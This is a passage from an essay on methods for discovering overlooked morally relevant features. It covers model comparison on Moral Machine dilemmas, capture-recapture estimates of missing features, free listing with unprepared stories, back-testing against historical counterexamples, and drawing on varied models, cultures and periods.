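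The largest gaps between the simple model's predictions and the network's were more useful. They came from dilemmas where a human was crossing illegally, an animal was crossing legally, and the car had to swerve to spare the human. The simple model added its two penalties. In one of these dilemmas, it predicted that 70% of people would kill the human, while the network predicted 27% and 30% actually did. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a principle that humans come before animals. In later rounds they added further distinctions, such as doctors versus other people, and then combinations of them. After four rounds, the simple model was as accurate as the network.

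They then ran new experiments with about 2,000 people to check three of the effects:

- When the choice was between a human and a dog, people saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other men.
- People held illegal crossing against children less when the children were alone than when an adult was with them. Three of the four differences that the researchers had predicted were statistically significant.
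- When there was no crossing signal, people gave women and athletes in the car's path more benefit of the doubt than men and large people. The results matched all of the researchers' predictions.

The second effect suggests a plausible moral dimension, whether someone is old enough to be responsible for breaking a rule. The first may only reflect a prejudice. The method finds factors that influence people's verdicts, so someone still has to argue that a factor *should* influence them before adding it to a list of morally relevant features.

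Comparing the two models also reveals only factors that varied in the data. The network received 42 numbers for each dilemma: 20 character counts for each side, the car's position and the crossing signal. Every factor that Agrawal and colleagues found is a grouping or combination of these. Whether somebody pushed a pedestrian into the road would surely matter, but no dilemma includes it, so the comparison could not reveal it.

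Later work has made the method faster. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, replaced the specially trained network with Centaur, a general model of human behaviour, and had a language model revise the simple model where its predictions were much worse than Centaur's. Within five rounds, the revised models fitted people's choices almost as well as Centaur. But people were choosing between two fictitious products rated by four experts, and nobody seems to have applied the automated version to moral cases. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) returned to the Moral Machine with a small network that researchers can inspect in detail. The network reached 77% accuracy, but it too works from the coded characters.

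A searcher could loosen this restriction by giving the flexible model whole stories and the simple model only her labels. If the flexible model predicts verdicts much better, the labels leave out something in the text that matters. For promises, the simple model would predict "wrong" for every plain breach, while the flexible model would learn to make an exception for threats. Morlat and colleagues' system, which looks for features that separate groups of scenarios with different verdicts, could then suggest a name for the difference. To help choose which stories to read first, the searcher could look for disagreement among several models, which Zhang and colleagues used to find conflicts in model specifications. The missing feature would still have to appear in some of the stories.

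### What two lists suggest about a third

Suppose two philosophers separately list everything that can affect whether breaking a promise is wrong. One lists 20 features and the other 15, and 10 are on both lists. Together they have listed 25 different features.

They can also estimate how many they have both missed. Two-thirds of the shorter list (10 of 15) also appears on the longer one. If the shorter list is a fair sample of all the relevant features, the longer list must contain about two-thirds of the total. Twenty is two-thirds of 30, so about five features are missing from both. In general, if the lists have $N_A$ and $N_B$ features and share $N_{AB}$, the estimated total is

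$$N \approx \frac{N_A N_B}{N_{AB}}$$

Biologists call this *capture-recapture*. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and count the marked animals in a second catch. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to an 1896 study of fish migrating into a Danish fjord, and apply it to searches for relevant papers. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) applies it to lists of causes.

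The estimate of five missing features is very uncertain. Webster and Kemp give a more careful formula for two people who each try to find everything:

$$\text{expected number missing} = \frac{(N_A - N_{AB} + 1)(N_B - N_{AB} + 1)}{N_{AB}} = \frac{11 \times 6}{10} = 6.6$$

Their formula for the standard deviation gives about 5 here, so the philosophers might have missed two features or a dozen.

These formulas also need assumptions that moral lists may not meet. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which estimates deaths in the Gaza conflict, sets out the usual ones: the population stays the same, every member is equally likely to turn up, the lists are independent, and nobody makes mistakes in matching members across lists. Matching is harder for moral features than for fish. If one philosopher writes "coercion" and the other writes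 "threats", somebody has to decide whether these are the same feature. If the philosophers miss two matches, the overlap falls from ten to eight and the estimated total rises from 30 to 37.5.

Shared blind spots are a more serious problem. Suppose 50 features really matter, of which 20 are familiar and 30 are obscure, and each philosopher has the same chances of thinking of them:

| | Familiar | Obscure | Total |
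|---|---|---|---|
| Features that matter | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Chance that a philosopher lists each one | 90% | 10% | |
| Expected number on one list | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| Expected number on both lists | 16.2 | 0.3 | 16.5 |

The estimated total is $21 \times 21 / 16.5$, or about 27. The two lists together contain 25 or 26 features, so the philosophers would conclude that they had missed one or two, when they have missed about 24.

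The estimate is too low whenever the features that one person finds easy to think of are also easy for the other. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the chances that each philosopher lists a given feature, and $\bar{p}_A$ and $\bar{p}_B$ are their averages over all the features, then the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{\text{Cov}(p_A, p_B)}{\bar{p}_A\,\bar{p}_B}}$$

The covariance is positive when the two philosophers tend to overlook the same features, which pushes the estimate below $N$. If they tend to overlook different features, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high. For example, a lawyer and a nurse might produce long lists with almost no overlap, which would suggest hundreds of missing features.

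Webster and Kemp warn that when some items are much harder to find than others, both searchers will overestimate how thorough they have been. They still consider a lower bound better than no estimate. That seems right as long as people report it as "at least 30" instead of "30".

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* reports that for 100 dilemmas, lists by three leading models from 2025 and 2026 captured 84% to 89% of the moral considerations on philosophers' lists. Language models have learned from a great deal of philosophers' writing, so the two probably share many blind spots, and the best model's lists are probably less complete than the roughly 89% that capture-recapture would estimate. Even Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model from 2024, captured 81%, which suggests that most of the philosophers' considerations were easy to think of.

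The differences between the lists may be more useful to a searcher than the overlap. In a set of 100 dilemmas that the researchers chose because the philosophers' lists seemed to contain the most unique items, 11 models together produced 5,748 items that the philosophers lacked. The reverse comparisons gave 2,542. Nearly half of the models' extra items were about practical wisdom or framing, such as whether an answer connects its reasoning to its conclusion, and many of these aren't features of a case. But the models also mentioned deception or manipulation 185 times where the philosophers hadn't, against 23 times the other way, and humiliation or shame 47 times against 4. Philosophers more often added general duties and effects on someone's career. A searcher could check her own list for each of these considerations, even if she doesn't trust any estimate of the total.

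### Asking what matters in an unprepared story

People often notice features of a particular situation that they wouldn't think of when writing a general list. In *free listing*, a searcher shows readers a story, asks which facts matter morally, and only then compares their answers with her taxonomy. Any answer that doesn't fit the taxonomy is a candidate for a new dimension.

The stories about Maya and Tom would be poor material. If a story mentions that Tom's sister will drive him to the airport, readers will assume that this matters, since there is no other reason to mention her. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, call such features "pre-highlighted". They note that writers of moral test cases usually remove irrelevant details, choose loaded verbs such as "steal" or "save", and end with a question that makes the dilemma explicit. The writer has already decided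 what matters, so readers are unlikely to mention anything the writer overlooked.

Almost all research on the moral abilities of language models uses cases of this sort. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found only one possible exception. They compare the practice to doing "99% of the work" for the model and testing it on the rest. In 49 of the papers, the researchers also built their cases around an explicit ethical or conceptual framework. Nearly all of these frameworks came from Western philosophy and psychology, and features they leave out probably seldom appear in the cases.

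Kilov and colleagues tested whether this makes a difference. In one experiment, they took 12 stories from published datasets and asked six language models and ordinary people what mattered in each. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. They rated four of the models better than the human answers at identifying the relevant features, and they rated none of the models worse.

For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues prepared 12 new stories that avoided loaded language and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. This time the judges rated three models worse than the ordinary people and none better. The fitted scores imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer would beat the human one in about 53% of comparisons for the published stories, but only 41% for the new ones. Professional philosophers' answers did no better than ordinary people's.

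The experiments don't show how complete anyone's answers were, because the judges only picked the better of two. The human answers were also better than average, since the researchers chose the best of several for each story. The sample was small too, with only 12 stories, all about everyday relationships.

The models are also out of date. In 2026, Kilov and colleagues got stable feature lists from eight newer models, which suggests that irrelevant details no longer affect the best models as much. But stable lists can still be incomplete, since a model that always omitted the same feature would produce equally stable lists.

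The 2026 cases are also unsuitable for finding new dimensions. GPT-5.4 wrote them to illustrate the five moral foundations, alone and in pairs, in four social settings, and the researchers favoured the clearest examples. A feature that belongs to no foundation would rarely matter in such a case. Diaries, letters of complaint and court records would be better sources, because their authors weren't trying to illustrate a taxonomy.

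Even with good stories, readers tend to leave out what they take for granted, such as the assumption that the same people will exist whatever anyone does. Readers also mention facts that don't matter, so the searcher has to test each one by changing it and asking for new verdicts.

### Testing a coverage measure on old mistakes

Researchers could *back-test* a coverage measure on moral principles that people once accepted and later rejected because of a counterexample. The test would check whether the measure, using only the features people had listed at the time, would have marked cases like the counterexample as untested.

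No published study appears to have done this for moral principles. The closest equivalents are studies of software. For example, Chen and colleagues checked whether test suites with higher coverage detected 231 real bugs.

To back-test the measure, researchers could choose a principle and find the date of its best-known counterexample. They would take a list of features from before that date, such as Ross's duties if the counterexample appeared after 1930. They would then collect the cases philosophers had discussed by that date, label them by those features, and calculate the coverage. Last, they would label the counterexample. If its cell is empty, the measure would have given a useful warning. If earlier cases fill the cell, the counterexample would have counted as a duplicate, and the measure fails the back-test.

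The invented 1950 philosopher's list, on which the 14-year-old girl's choice counted as a duplicate of the poisoning, would have failed in this way. But because that list is invented, it isn't evidence of how often real lists fail.

A back-test also has to account for chance. A measure that marks 90% of cells as untested will flag about 90% of counterexamples even if it is useless. Suppose researchers find 20 refuted principles, and the measure leaves 30% of the cells untested on average. If counterexamples were scattered at random, about six would fall in untested cells. Finding 15 there would be strong evidence that the measure works, while finding seven would be almost no evidence.

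Hindsight is harder to remove, because anyone who chooses the old list or labels the old cases today knows which counterexample was found later. Researchers can reduce this problem by using lists published at the time and by hiding the counterexample from the people labelling the cases until they have labelled everything else.

They might also use a language model whose training data doesn't mention the counterexample. Several groups have recently trained models only on old texts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one and a test for leaks of later knowledge. The researchers compiled 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and asked the model about them. If it correctly describes events from after its cutoff date, its training data probably includes some later text. Leaks of moral ideas would be harder to detect, because ideas seldom have a clear date.

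Such a model could write cases for the "worse off" principle, and researchers could check whether any of them involve an act that determines who will exist. If none did, the model might have failed because it is weak rather than because nobody had thought of the idea yet. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, the chat version of Talkie-1930 scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, compared with 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Researchers should therefore first check that the model can find counterexamples that people of its period already knew.

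Another option is to prompt a stronger model to respond as if it were in the past. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) studies prompts that tell a current model to use only what was publicly known before a given year and to assume it has no later knowledge. However, the model was still trained on Parfit's work, and researchers could not easily tell whether that work had influenced the cases it wrote.

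### Different models, cultures and periods

All of these methods work better when the people or models miss different things. In the example with 50 features, a third philosopher with the same habits as the first two would add fewer than three new features on average. Someone from another tradition who had a 50% chance of listing each feature, familiar or obscure, would add about 12. She would list fewer of the familiar features than the first two did, but they have already found nearly all of those.

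It is less clear whether another language model would help this much. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of research in the field, cites a study which found that models trained mainly on English emphasised personal autonomy, while models trained on Chinese prioritised family and social cohesion. In another study, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit, Llama 2 blamed the narrator in 79% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared the narrator in 87%. These differences are large, but they are in verdicts and priorities, and two models could list the same features and still disagree about how much each one matters.

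Models may also share blind spots, because their developers train them on much of the same text, and the Moral Dilemma Dataset found that they draw on fewer values than people do. Ten models may therefore provide much less variety than ten people from different places. A searcher can check this by having each source list features separately and counting how many new ones each adds. If the tenth model adds no new features and the first farmer from another country adds six, she should talk to more farmers.

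Older periods may help because people then took different things for granted. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese whose training text ends in 1840, so it is distant from most current models in culture and time. Its answers about promises might include the question of whether the promiser was entitled to make the promise without the family's consent. The promise principle doesn't cover this, yet it could matter today if, say, Maya's teenage son promised Tom the use of her car. The answers might also include the view that a promise to a superior binds more than a promise to a servant. Most people now would reject that, so the searcher would have to argue about each suggestion before adding it to her list.

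Old texts are least likely to help with acts that were impossible at the time of writing. No one in 1840 had to decide whether to keep a promise to destroy a frozen embryo, or whether a promise to a person still binds when a computer program answers messages in that person's name.
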